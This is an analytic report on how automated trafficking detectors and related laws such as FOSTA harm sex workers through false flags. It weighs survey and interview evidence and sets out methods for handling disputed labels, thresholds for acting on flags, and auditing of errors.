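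The study is stronger evidence about how recipients feel than about whether the texts work. Nobody counted how many victims the messages had helped. Some of the 24 interviewees had never received one of the messages, and all 24 had volunteered after seeing a flyer, which someone under a trafficker's control is unlikely to do. The researchers also disclose that they began by asking how to improve outreach to victims and came to believe during the project that police should not arrest adults for sex work.

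The texts could be worth sending even if few people reply. Suppose a charity texts 1,000 advertisers, of whom 40 are victims, and 5% of each group reply. It will hear from two victims and 48 other people. If one text in 200 is seen by someone who is dangerous to the recipient, the campaign will also put five people at risk. Hearing from two victims might justify annoying many people, but putting five in danger is much harder to justify. The study measured neither the number of victims reached nor the number of people put at risk.

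### The closure of Backpage and FOSTA-SESTA

In April 2018, sex workers across the United States lost their largest advertising site at once, whether or not anyone suspected them of anything. Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before President Trump signed FOSTA-SESTA (often just FOSTA). The seizure did not depend on the new law. According to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, prosecutors have mostly used older laws on racketeering and money laundering against such sites.

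FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the site contributes to sex trafficking. People injured by these aggravated offences can sue for damages. The law also narrowed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

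FOSTA's basic offence does not require force, fraud or coercion. A site with a perfect trafficking detector could remove every victim's ad and still break the law with the ads that remained. The law therefore gives sites a strong reason to remove ads by both victims and willing sex workers, and little reason to distinguish between them. Craigslist and Reddit deleted content before the president signed the law.

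*Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure the effects on sex workers. Blunt and Wolf belong to Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers and allies that opposes the law. About 18 months after the law took effect, they circulated an online questionnaire through Twitter and a coalition of New York organisations, and 98 people replied. They also interviewed 38 mainly street-based workers through a mutual-aid group in western Massachusetts (some of the tables give 41 or 36).

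Of the online group, 72% said their finances had become less stable since April 2018, and 81% were having difficulty advertising. Two-fifths had found more than half of their clients through Backpage, where ads were free, and almost half could not afford an ad elsewhere. About a fifth had lost access to online safety resources, such as lists of violent clients. Some said they had returned to working for a pimp or other manager. The street-based workers had depended much less on the internet, and only 19% reported greater financial instability. However, 40% had noticed more people working on the street.

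The survey is less clear about violence. Blunt and Wolf write that 33.8% of the online group reported an increase in violence from clients. Their table shows only that 32 people had experienced violence since April 2018 and 35 had before then. The later period was less than two years, while the earlier one covered a person's whole life or career, so violence may well have become more frequent. But the figures count people who experienced any violence, so they cannot show how often it happened.

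Both groups were self-selected. Sex workers who were angry about the law had more reason to answer, while those who had left the trade or lost internet access were unlikely to see the online questionnaire. Of the 98 online respondents, 68 were white and two were Black. The survey is good evidence that many people lost income and contacts, but its percentages do not apply to sex workers in general. Since the seizure and the law came within a week of each other, it is also impossible to tell how much each contributed. Both were government actions against websites, and neither involved a detector.

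Prosecutors have rarely used the new offence. GAO found one case with a lesser FOSTA charge, from 2019, and only one with an aggravated charge by March 2021. The aggravated charge was against the owner of CityXGuide, a site that carried sex ads. The owner pleaded guilty in 2021, the first guilty plea under the law, and received a 97-month sentence, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2022). One person had sought damages under FOSTA, but a court dismissed the case. Justice Department officials attributed the low use to the law being new and older charges having worked well. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call FOSTA useless after three years.

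According to a 2019 FBI document cited by GAO, the bureau became significantly less able to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators after Backpage closed. Police knew the site well, and it generally answered legal requests for information. Many of its competitors moved their servers or registration abroad, where a formal request for evidence can take months or years. Spam and scams also increased on the remaining advertising sites, so anyone searching them has more irrelevant material to sort through. The document is the FBI's assessment of its own work, not a count of missed victims, but the FBI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of a federal operation.

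In July 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld FOSTA against a constitutional challenge but interpreted it narrowly. Reason's *Court Says Prostitution Law Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reports that the court ruled the law covers only aiding or abetting "the prostitution of another person", not general discussion or advocacy of sex work. EFF, an American digital-rights group, welcomed the greater protection for sex workers and their advocates but said that websites still faced uncertainty. The offence remains in the US Code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2421A*.

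A ruling in August 2026 may make websites even more cautious. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect a company from being sued. Mike Masnick, whose article appears among Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, argues that the law was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases early. The lawsuits were against social media companies and did not concern FOSTA. But if even weak claims cost more to defend, websites have another reason to delete an ad or account when in doubt.

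### Lost accounts and lower visibility

Sex workers also lose accounts on payment apps and social media. In the survey by Blunt and Wolf, a third of the online respondents said a payment company had closed their account, and many of those said the company had kept their balance. One respondent lost $500 around 2015 after a client put the worker's professional email address in a payment note. Another lost a Venmo account in December 2017 while homeless and using it to collect donations. Venmo told the user that the account was being used to "sell services or gambling".

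Both closures happened before FOSTA. Respondents blamed careless payment notes, disputed charges and reports from clients, any of which could have prompted a person or a program to act. Blunt and Wolf also cite community research that found at least 29 payment services whose terms explicitly exclude sex workers. A company that enforces such a rule will close a willing sex worker's account without suspecting any trafficking. The losses are well documented, but their main cause appears to be company policy on sexual services, and the role of software is unknown.

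Establishing why some people become less visible on social media is even harder. Many respondents mentioned "shadowbanning", in which a platform keeps an account open but leaves it out of searches or other people's feeds. They said colleagues' accounts no longer appeared even when they searched for the exact name. Sex workers who use these accounts to find clients or share warnings can lose income and safety information without notice.

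Blunt, Coombes and colleagues (2020) followed up with a survey of 262 sex workers, activists and protesters about their experiences that summer. Respondents had noticed significant changes in how platforms moderated content, and people who were both sex workers and activists reported the worst effects. Automated ranking very probably plays a part, since no platform could order everyone's feed by hand. But users cannot see why a post reached fewer people, and according to the earlier survey, shadowbanning began before FOSTA and cannot be attributed directly to it. Neither survey shows that a trafficking detector caused the effects respondents reported.

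### Banks that monitor transactions

Banks use software to look for trafficking. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires them to report suspicious activity, and the Treasury has published lists of financial warning signs for trafficking. Banks that wilfully fail to report can face civil or criminal penalties, so a bank in doubt has good reason to file.

*AI is transforming the fight against trafficking* (Donovan, 2025) describes a British case in which this kind of monitoring worked. Software from ThetaRay alerted the bank Santander to a 34-year-old man who made regular payments to budget airlines, mobile phone companies and two websites, Vivastreet and Gumtree. Both sites carry many kinds of ads, including some for adult services. Santander passed the case to the National Crime Agency, and the case led to the discovery of a trafficking network. The bank's head of transaction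 monitoring said that nobody would have noticed the pattern without the software.

A sex worker who tours could make very similar payments for flights, a second phone and ads. Santander acknowledges that its software finds unusual activity but cannot identify which of it is legitimate. About 17 employees review the alerts and consider whether a customer's transactions make sense as a whole. Donovan does not report how many alerts they reviewed for each trafficking case, or what happened to the other customers.

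Olivia Snow, a dominatrix and researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Donovan that sex workers have reported frozen bank accounts for decades. Snow cannot send money from her own account and suspects her work is the reason, but does not expect to find out. American banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them as suspicious, so a customer can rarely trace a blocked payment to a particular alert. Trafficking software is only suspected of contributing to the harm from frozen accounts.

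### Hotels and borders

Hotel staff look for sex workers as well. Some hotels have long printed out escort ads, kept them behind the front desk and compared the photos with their guests, according to The Daily Beast's *Why AI Is Detaining Sex Workers at the Border*. One respondent to Blunt and Wolf's survey described police officers who posed as clients to check that the respondent was not underage, and who searched the hotel room. Sometimes the officers told the staff about the sex work, and the hotel then made the respondent leave, even though the officers had confirmed that nobody in the room was a child. This was in effect a false positive, although the account doesn't mention any software.

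For the article in The Daily Beast, a reporter who is also a sex worker spoke to a dozen people whom officers had detained at the American and Canadian borders over the previous decade. Every story involved surveillance that was "analog, not algorithmic", though the reporter had expected to hear that facial recognition had matched travellers to their ads. The reporting does not support the headline's claim that AI is to blame for the detention of sex workers at borders.

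In September 2013, US officers at Toronto airport stopped a Canadian escort, whom the article calls Naomi, and banned her from the United States for ten years. They then searched her flight records for travel companions and compared them with the colleagues in her ads for joint bookings. One of these colleagues, "Sydney", hid her face in her own ads and left both of her phones at home when she travelled. In August 2014, she was on her way to a beach holiday with her wife's family when officers in Boston stopped her, and she received a five-year ban.

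The officers connected the two women much as software connects ads that share a phone number or a photo. They were right about the connection and about the work. Neither woman was accused of trafficking, so a better way to identify traffickers would not have helped them. Software could still make such cases more common, because it can look for these connections in seconds for every advertiser in an archive, while the officers did so by hand for one.

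Other travellers came under suspicion for simpler reasons. Officers in Vancouver detained Jack, a transmasculine and non-binary British sex worker, for about seven hours before letting him through. He suspects they held him because they saw a young woman travelling alone in revealing clothes. The dozen interviews show that entry bans and long detentions happen, but not how often. These harms come from border policing and immigration law, and have no clear link to an automated detector.

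### Raids, arrest and deportation

Arrest is among the most serious consequences a flag can have, and some sex workers are arrested much more often than others. In Blunt and Wolf's survey, 7% of the online group and 29% of the street-based group had been arrested for an offence related to sex work. Another 18.5% of the online group had dealt with the police without being arrested. The two groups differ in income, drug use and much else, so working online does not explain the whole gap. But officers can see people working on the street, and several street-based workers described arrests that began when they were just walking or had got into a car.

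The most specific figures on transgender workers also concern street policing. Blunt and Wolf cite research from Brooklyn in which women of colour, many of them transgender, made up 89% of arrests for loitering for the purposes of prostitution. They also cite a survey of 304 people by the Center for Court Innovation, a research organisation in New York. Of those surveyed, 27% said police had harassed them over their gender presentation, 30% said an officer had threatened them with violence, and 15% said an officer had raped them by demanding sex in exchange for not making an arrest. Officers base loitering arrests on what they see, not on an automated score. New York repealed the loitering offence in 2021, but someone who has been through this may still be afraid to open the door to an officer who has come to offer help.

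The evidence on Asian massage workers is mostly about who gets flagged. Donovan reports that a 2016 model trained on sex ads learned to treat the word "Asian" as a sign of trafficking, and the 2026 job-ad classifier marked most massage ads as risky. These faults make it more likely that an Asian woman who works willingly will come under suspicion. Such suspicion is much older than the software. The Page Act of 1875, an early American immigration law, barred East Asian women on the assumption that they were coming to work as prostitutes. None of these studies follows a massage worker from a flag to a raid, so they don't show that flags lead to raids, though the fear that they do is well founded.

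The same is true of migrants and deportation. British campaigners have warned about immigration detention after brothel raids, but their warnings describe what police and immigration officers do once they arrive, not how many of the raids began with software. A system that sends officers to more addresses would presumably lead to more raids.

| Harm | Main evidence | Cause | Would a more accurate trafficking detector prevent it? |
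|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted texts | Interviews with 24 sex workers | Automated scraping and messaging | Mostly, if charities wrote only to people it selected |
| Exposure to a violent partner through a text | Interviewees' concerns | Feared | Partly, but victims would still face the risk |
| Lost ads and income after April 2018 | Survey of 98 online workers | Law and the seizure of a website | No |
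| Closed payment accounts | A third of the same 98 people | Mainly company rules; role of software unknown | No |
| Lower visibility on social media | Two surveys | Unclear; ranking software suspected | Probably not |
| Bank payments blocked after a trafficking alert | One customer's suspicion | Feared | Yes, if a false alert was the reason |
| Loss of a hotel room | One respondent's account | Police and hotel staff | Sometimes |
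| Detention or a ban at the border | Interviews with 12 people | Border officers and immigration law | No |
| Arrest | Surveys and Brooklyn arrest figures | Policing and laws against sex work | Sometimes, if a false flag led to a sting |
| Deportation after a flag | Campaigners' warnings | Feared; raids themselves are a policing practice | Not for victims |

Most of the documented harms in the table fall on people because they sell sex, not because someone mistook them for trafficking victims. More accurate detection would do little for them as long as a police visit can end in an arrest for prostitution.

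### Missed victims and uncounted errors

Victims can be harmed even when they are correctly flagged. The Brooklyn police sent people they had arrested for loitering to Human Trafficking Intervention Courts, so any victims among them had to be arrested before they got help. If a bank's software correctly flagged an account that a gang had forced someone to use for online scams, the police might well charge the account holder. Immigration officers could deport a trafficked migrant to the place where her trafficker recruited her.

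Sometimes a flag leads to no help. According to Donovan's summary, a Forbes investigation found that Spotlight, the police search tool, collected ads from willing sex workers alongside those of exploited children. It also found that police used the databases to watch women from a distance without stepping in when they were in danger. The software made this surveillance possible, but the officers decided not to act.

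But victims also suffer when nobody finds them. The survivors who spoke to the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner had experienced severe violence, and for someone in that position even a clumsy intervention may be better than none. The Santander case shows that monitoring can uncover a network that staff would have missed. The FBI's difficulties after Backpage closed suggest that investigators find fewer victims when they lose a good source of information.

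How these harms compare depends heavily on what follows a flag. Suppose that one flag in 20 is right, and that one police visit in ten to a willing sex worker ends in an arrest or the loss of a home. Police would then seriously harm about two people for every victim they met. If officers recognised only half of the victims, they would harm about four people for every victim they identified. If a charity texted the people on the same list, and one text in 200 put the recipient in danger, it would endanger about one non-victim for every ten victims it texted. But fewer victims might be able to respond to a text than to a visit, so texting could also help fewer of them.

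These rates are invented because the studies do not report real ones. The interviews and surveys describe sex workers' experiences, but none measures how many people an automated system has wrongly flagged or what share of those people were harmed. The surveys sampled sex workers rather than people known to have been flagged, and most respondents could not know whether software had ever flagged them.

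In Blunt and Wolf's survey, 20 of the 98 online respondents said that someone else had identified them as a trafficking victim, but only 10 said they had been trafficked by their own definition. At least 10 people had therefore been given a label they did not accept. Some of those labels may have been legally correct, since eight respondents had started selling sex before they were 18. The published figures do not show who made the identifications or whether software played a part.

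## How to build and use a detector when its labels are disputed

Experts cannot reliably recognise trafficking, and the same is true of other things software is used to detect. Child-protection agencies score families for the risk of neglect, benefits offices look for fraud, and social media companies look for extremism. In each field, the people who label the examples may disagree or lack the facts. Several precautions can reduce the harm from wrong flags, though each requires money or time, or makes the tool appear less certain.

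### Naming the output

The label "high trafficking risk" gives an officer only a conclusion. If the screen instead says "this job ad's phone number also appears on an escort site", the officer can think of reasons for that fact, such as a massage parlour needing a receptionist.

Researchers often describe their labels accurately but then describe the output in terms the labels don't support. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a shared number "does not directly observe trafficking outcomes", yet they present their method as a way to identify potential traffickers. Saxena writes that the main aim of linking ads by author is to help police set priorities, not to identify trafficking ads directly. But the same passage describes the tool as "detecting potential indicators of human trafficking-related content", when it estimates whether two ads have the same author.

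| System | Name in use | What the output means |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 job-ad classifier | Trafficking-at-risk ad | The wording resembles ads whose phone number is also on an escort site |
| InfoShield | Suspicious ad | The ad shares a template with at least one other ad |
| Lists of linked ads from Freeman, Bott and colleagues | Individual | Text, photos or phone numbers connect these ads |
| British analysis with the STIM checklist | Ad with recognised trafficking indicators | The ad has at least one of 16 listed features |

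The plainer names are harder to sell, and they leave the officer to decide what the fact means. Some officers prefer this, and asked the Memex researchers for specific clues instead of a risk score. But a plain name offers little protection if the officer already believes the clue means trafficking. An officer who thinks two women sharing a phone must have a pimp would still visit Dana and Irena.

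### Keeping the annotators' disagreement

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes majority voting as still the dominant way to settle disagreements between annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that it can produce inconsistent labels. If most of one group of annotators find a phrase offensive and most of another group do not, two texts containing that phrase can get opposite labels, depending on who labelled them. A vote can also override the annotator who knows most. If two officers and a sex worker labelled Irena's ad, the officers could outvote the only one who knew why a newcomer might ask a flatmate to write it.

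Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead train a single model to predict what each annotator would say:

1. The language model BERT converts a text into 768 numbers, which serve as the starting point for every prediction.
2. A small separate layer for each annotator converts those numbers into a prediction of that person's label.
3. In training, the model compares its predictions only with labels that exist, because most annotators have seen only some of the texts. For text *i*, the error is the sum of *ℓ*(*ŷ*<sub>ij</sub>, *y*<sub>ij</sub>) over every annotator *j* who labelled it, where *ŷ* is the predicted label, *y* is the real one and *ℓ* measures the gap between them.
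4. For a new text, the model gives one prediction per annotator. A user can still take a majority vote at this point, but can also see how far the predictions differ.

One simple measure of disagreement among annotators is the variance, *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of annotators the model predicts will say yes. It is 0 when they all agree and peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly.

The researchers tested the method on hate speech and on six emotions. The hate speech data consisted of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labeled by 18 annotators, with about three labels per post. On all seven tasks, the model predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority votes. Its uncertainty estimates also matched the annotators' disagreements better than standard measures did. The researchers suggest using this uncertainty to decide when the software should make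 no prediction or refer the case to a person.

Other methods model groups of annotators. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts whether the people a statement targets would find it harmful, and did this 22% better than a model that ignored differences between annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators who tend to agree, and outperformed both majority voting and individual modelling on 40 datasets in 18 languages. Grouping could suit a trafficking panel in which each officer, survivor or sex worker has time to label only a few hundred ads.

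Alvari and colleagues labeled an ad harmless whenever the officer and the survivor who reviewed it disagreed. A model trained on both opinions could instead predict that an ad would probably worry a survivor but not an officer.

It still could not determine which of them was right. Questions about hate speech and emotion may have no single correct answer, but whether someone is being coerced is largely a question of fact, even if no labeler knows the answer. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look for evidence outside the ad. Agreement is less informative, because a well-written ad could fool an officer, a survivor and a sex worker alike.

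The method also needs more labels. At one minute per ad, one person can label 10,000 ads in about 167 hours, so having three people each label every ad would take 500 hours in total.

### When to act on a flag

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged case is real, *B* the benefit of acting on a real case and *C* the harm of acting on a false one. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of acting is

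*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the rule is to act if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Here is an example with invented figures. Helping a victim get free is worth 1,000 points, and everyone who is texted or raided, including victims, suffers some harm on average. The harm from a text is mostly annoyance, plus a small risk that a violent partner sees it. The harm from a raid includes fear, arrests and lost homes.

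| | Text offering help | Police raid |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who get free as a result | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Average gain for a victim | 50 | 500 |
| Average harm to anyone | 2 | 100 |
| *B* (gain minus harm) | 48 | 400 |
| *C* | 2 | 100 |
| Act if *p* exceeds | 4% | 20% |

Suppose a detector flags 100 people, 5 of whom are victims. If a text gains 48 points for each victim and loses 2 for each other person, texting everyone on the list gives a net gain of 50 points (5 × 48 − 95 × 2). If a raid gains 400 points for each victim and loses 100 for each other person, raiding everyone gives a net loss of 7,500 (5 × 400 − 95 × 100). The same detector score therefore justifies texting these people but not raiding them, even though a raid is ten times as likely to free a victim.

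The case for sending the text depends heavily on the assumed harm. If the average harm were 4 points instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 8% and the charity should not send it. A charity cannot yet calculate its own threshold, because the outreach study did not measure these benefits and harms.

People will also disagree about the points, but the rule depends only on the ratio of *B* to *C*, and working out that ratio can reveal an unstated assumption. A police force that raids addresses when *p* is 5% is acting as if the benefit of one correct raid outweighed the harm of 19 wrong ones. If a raid usually ends with the victim's deportation, *B* may be negative, and then even a perfectly accurate detector would not justify a raid.

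Passing the threshold shows only that acting is better than doing nothing. In the example, when *p* is 21%, a raid has an expected value of 5 points and a text has 8.5, so the text is the better choice. Checking a photo against a missing-child file first may be better than either. A raid also needs legal grounds, whatever its expected value.

A model's score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of trafficking, and used for *p*, only if someone has compared the model's scores with real outcomes. The share of correct flags in a whole list can also be the wrong value for *p*. If 40% of the top 20 flags are right and 5% of the next 80 are, 12% of the whole list is right. Using 12% for every flag would rule out any raid, even though the top 20 flags pass the threshold. Developers should therefore report how often flags are right at each score level.

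They should also report precision at several base rates, because nobody knows how common trafficking is on a given site. The detector in the invented example near the start had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The precision formula gives these results:

| Base rate | Precision | Text (above 4%)? | Raid (above 20%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | No | No |
| 1% | 14% | Yes | No |
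| 4% | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 64% | Yes | Yes |

A police force that doesn't know whether its base rate is 1% or 4% cannot justify a raid by a detector's score alone. The calculation takes minutes once the error rates are known, but finding those rates takes much more work.

### Checking flagged and unflagged cases

To measure a detector's errors, investigators need to check random samples of both what it flags and what it doesn't. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 ads. Investigators check 200 flagged ads and find 20 real cases, which suggests about 50 among all 500. They also check 200 unflagged ads and find 2 real cases, or 1%, which suggests about 95 missed cases among the 9,500 unflagged ads. The detector has therefore probably found about a third of the total.

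The second estimate is very uncertain. Finding 2 cases in 200 is compatible with about 11 to 340 missed cases, and so with a recall of 13% to 81%. Even if the sample had contained no cases, the detector could still have missed some. A rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the rate of missed cases at 3 divided by the sample size, which here is 1.5%, or more than 140 cases.

Investigators can better estimate how many cases the detector missed, for the same effort, by checking a larger share of the ads that scored just below the cut-off, where missed cases are more likely. If they check one in five of those ads and one in 100 of the other unflagged ads, each case they find counts as five in the first group and 100 in the second. These checks burden the people in the ads more than they burden investigators, and most of those people have given nobody a reason to investigate them. Investigators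 should start with existing records and contact people only if they can do so safely.

Zhou and colleagues sampled both groups, but they checked the ads for warning signs instead of finding out what had happened to the workers. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), a study of job ads that lead to forced labour, shows what outcome records can add. Anti-slavery organisations supplied 164 ads from forced labour cases that they had confirmed through their own casework. The researchers compared these with 300 ads from employers whose reputation and legal compliance charity experts had checked.

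The positive labels are much stronger evidence than a shared phone number, but the positive and negative examples are probably too easy to tell apart. The sample sets confirmed forced labour against reputable employers and leaves out cases in between, such as a restaurant that underpays its staff but lets them leave, so a detector might learn to recognise respectable companies instead of forced labour. The confirmed cases also come from workers who reached a charity, and 35% of the sample is positive, far more than one would expect on a job board. The researchers say measures of agreement between annotators do not apply because the labels come from casework, but caseworkers also make judgements, and a second caseworker could review some of the files.

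For each flag, a useful record would include the date, the action someone took, the evidence they found, any harm that followed, and whether the case has been resolved. A file of these records is itself dangerous because it lists people who sell sex. Whoever keeps it should store the outcomes separately from the names and delete the names as soon as auditors no longer need them.

### Why human review may not help

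Having a person check every flag guards against false positives only if that person has information the software lacks. Developers often promise this kind of review in response to worries about false positives.

Suppose 10 of 200 flags are correct. A reviewer with access to outside evidence, such as missing-person records, approves 8 of the 10 real cases and 19 of the 190 others, so about 30% of the approved flags are correct, up from 5% before review. Another reviewer reads the same ads and looks for the signs the software used to flag them, such as broken English and "in-calls only". This reviewer finds those signs in almost every ad and approves 9 of the real cases and 171 of the others. Only 5% of the approved flags are correct, the same share as before review, but each approved file now records that a person confirmed the suspicion.

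An organisation can test its reviewers by mixing unflagged ads into their work and hiding the software's scores. It can also require that, before approving a flag, reviewers cite some evidence the software did not use. Both measures slow the work down, and the second requires reviewers to search further into the lives of people who are mostly not victims.

### Including the people a detector may wrongly flag

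Sex workers told Lugo-Graulich's team why several familiar warning signs were ordinary business practice, and the data later supported many of their explanations. Before writing any code, developers could pay sex workers, migrants and survivors to suggest innocent explanations for each feature, label ads, and supply examples they expect the software to get wrong.

Annotators' experience can change the labels in other fields too. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe a project on gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own lives and labelled the posts differently from graduate students.

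Testing should cover each group separately, because an average can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose migrants post a fifth of the harmless ads on a site, and the detector wrongly flags 17% of those ads and 2% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is only 5%, but migrants receive about two-thirds of the wrong flags.

The Council of Europe's *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Combating Trafficking in Human Beings* (2025) describes a 90-minute workshop where about 20 people from governments, charities, technology companies and universities discussed such errors. One of their four case studies was a tool that looks for minors in sex ads. According to the report, it often flagged consenting adults, particularly racialised and migrant sex workers, and the flags led to platform bans, policing and lost income. The people affected received no notice and had no way to appeal.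 This links flags to harm more directly than the surveys of sex workers do, but the report does not name the tool or give any figures, so the account is hard to check.

The participants wanted the people affected to help create the tools, not just comment on them. The facilitator, Thao Do-Ngoc of the University of Bath, recommends grants and stipends for this work. But a small panel cannot represent every sex worker, some people will refuse to help build a tool for the police, and a trafficker could learn from a published list of the tool's weaknesses. Telling an account holder about a flag may also warn a trafficker. That is a reason to delay notice during an active investigation, but not to deny an appeal to someone whose account a website has already closed.

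### A comparison with child abuse images

More figures exist for another kind of automated detection, the reporting of suspected child sexual abuse material. American companies must report any they find to NCMEC, which passes many of the reports to police abroad.

In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published figures on the 4,192 reports that Irish police had received from NCMEC in 2020. Police confirmed 852 of them, or 20%, as abuse material and found that at least 471, or 11%, were not. The other 2,869 fell into neither group, so the share of all reports that were correct could be anywhere from 20% to 89%. Among the reports with a clear answer, it was 64%. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office judged that 106,353 of the 205,728 reports it received in 2024, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law.

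These figures cover a whole reporting system, including user complaints and human checks, so they are not the error rate of any one program. They do show that police can count the outcomes of the reports they receive, which nobody appears to have done for a full set of trafficking flags. The Irish group also objected that police kept data on people they had cleared, and any record of outcomes carries that risk.

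The comparison fails for images that investigators already know. Software can recognise an exact copy from its digital fingerprint, and tools such as PhotoDNA also recognise slightly altered copies. Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, has put its false match rate at about one in 50 billion. Someone has already established that the original shows abuse, so a copy shows it too. A match between sex ads doesn't establish trafficking in the same way, because Irena could copy a trafficker's ad word for word and still be working independently.

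New images are a closer parallel, because software has to estimate what they show. In 2022 The New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his small son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and the company closed the father's account and did not restore it after police cleared him. The Malta workshop discussed adults who faced legal trouble and damage to their reputations after software mistook them for minors. The parallel is still imperfect, because a reviewer can see the main evidence in a new image but not in a sex ad.

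### What official bodies ask for

In September 2026, GRETA and a task force of the Council of the Baltic Sea States (CBSS) published a joint policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trafficking: Threats, Responses, and Ethical Considerations*. GRETA is the expert group on trafficking at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The task force has led anti-trafficking work in the Baltic Sea region since 2006, according to CBSS's *Anti-trafficking*.

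The Council of Europe's *GRETA holds its 58th plenary meeting* (2026), a page of news items, summarises the brief. The brief covers how traffickers use AI, for instance to recruit victims and forge documents, and how investigators and charities use it, for instance to recognise faces and advise victims. It warns of discriminatory bias, breaches of privacy and over-reliance on AI's conclusions. It also sets out six principles. Someone must be accountable for what a tool does, its workings should be explainable, and it should treat people fairly. Humans should supervise it, keep personal data private and secure, and meet the standards of their professions when they use it.

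These principles support most of the precautions above, but the summary contains no accuracy standard and no test that a tool must pass. The policy brief has no legal force and cannot add duties to the Council of Europe's anti-trafficking convention, which binds all 46 Council member states, as well as Belarus and Israel. GRETA monitors compliance with the convention, so it could raise the principles in its reports on individual countries.

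The Malta workshop's report went further on procedure, recommending enforceable rules that would require a human rights impact assessment before anyone deploys a tool, along with independent oversight and a way to complain. The report is not binding either, and it describes ethical frameworks as "critical but non-binding". It relies on existing law for legal force, including the EU's data protection rules and AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which binds only states that join it.

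The AI Act is the most specific of these. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and software that scores sex ads could well qualify. The rules for high-risk systems cover accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. They would be less likely to apply to a charity that texts everyone who advertises in a city, because its software does not assess anyone.

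PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has asked for similar assessments before governments use AI in migration and asylum procedures. This matters for migrants when flags about them reach immigration officers, but the assembly's recommendations aren't binding.

In a 2026 report on the United Kingdom, GRETA itself praised the use of web-crawling technology to detect trafficking and gather evidence, according to PILA's *GRETA Welcomes UK Anti-Trafficking Measures but Calls for Further Reform* (2026). This praise is compatible with the later warning about over-reliance if officers use the software to find evidence but do not treat its flags as evidence.
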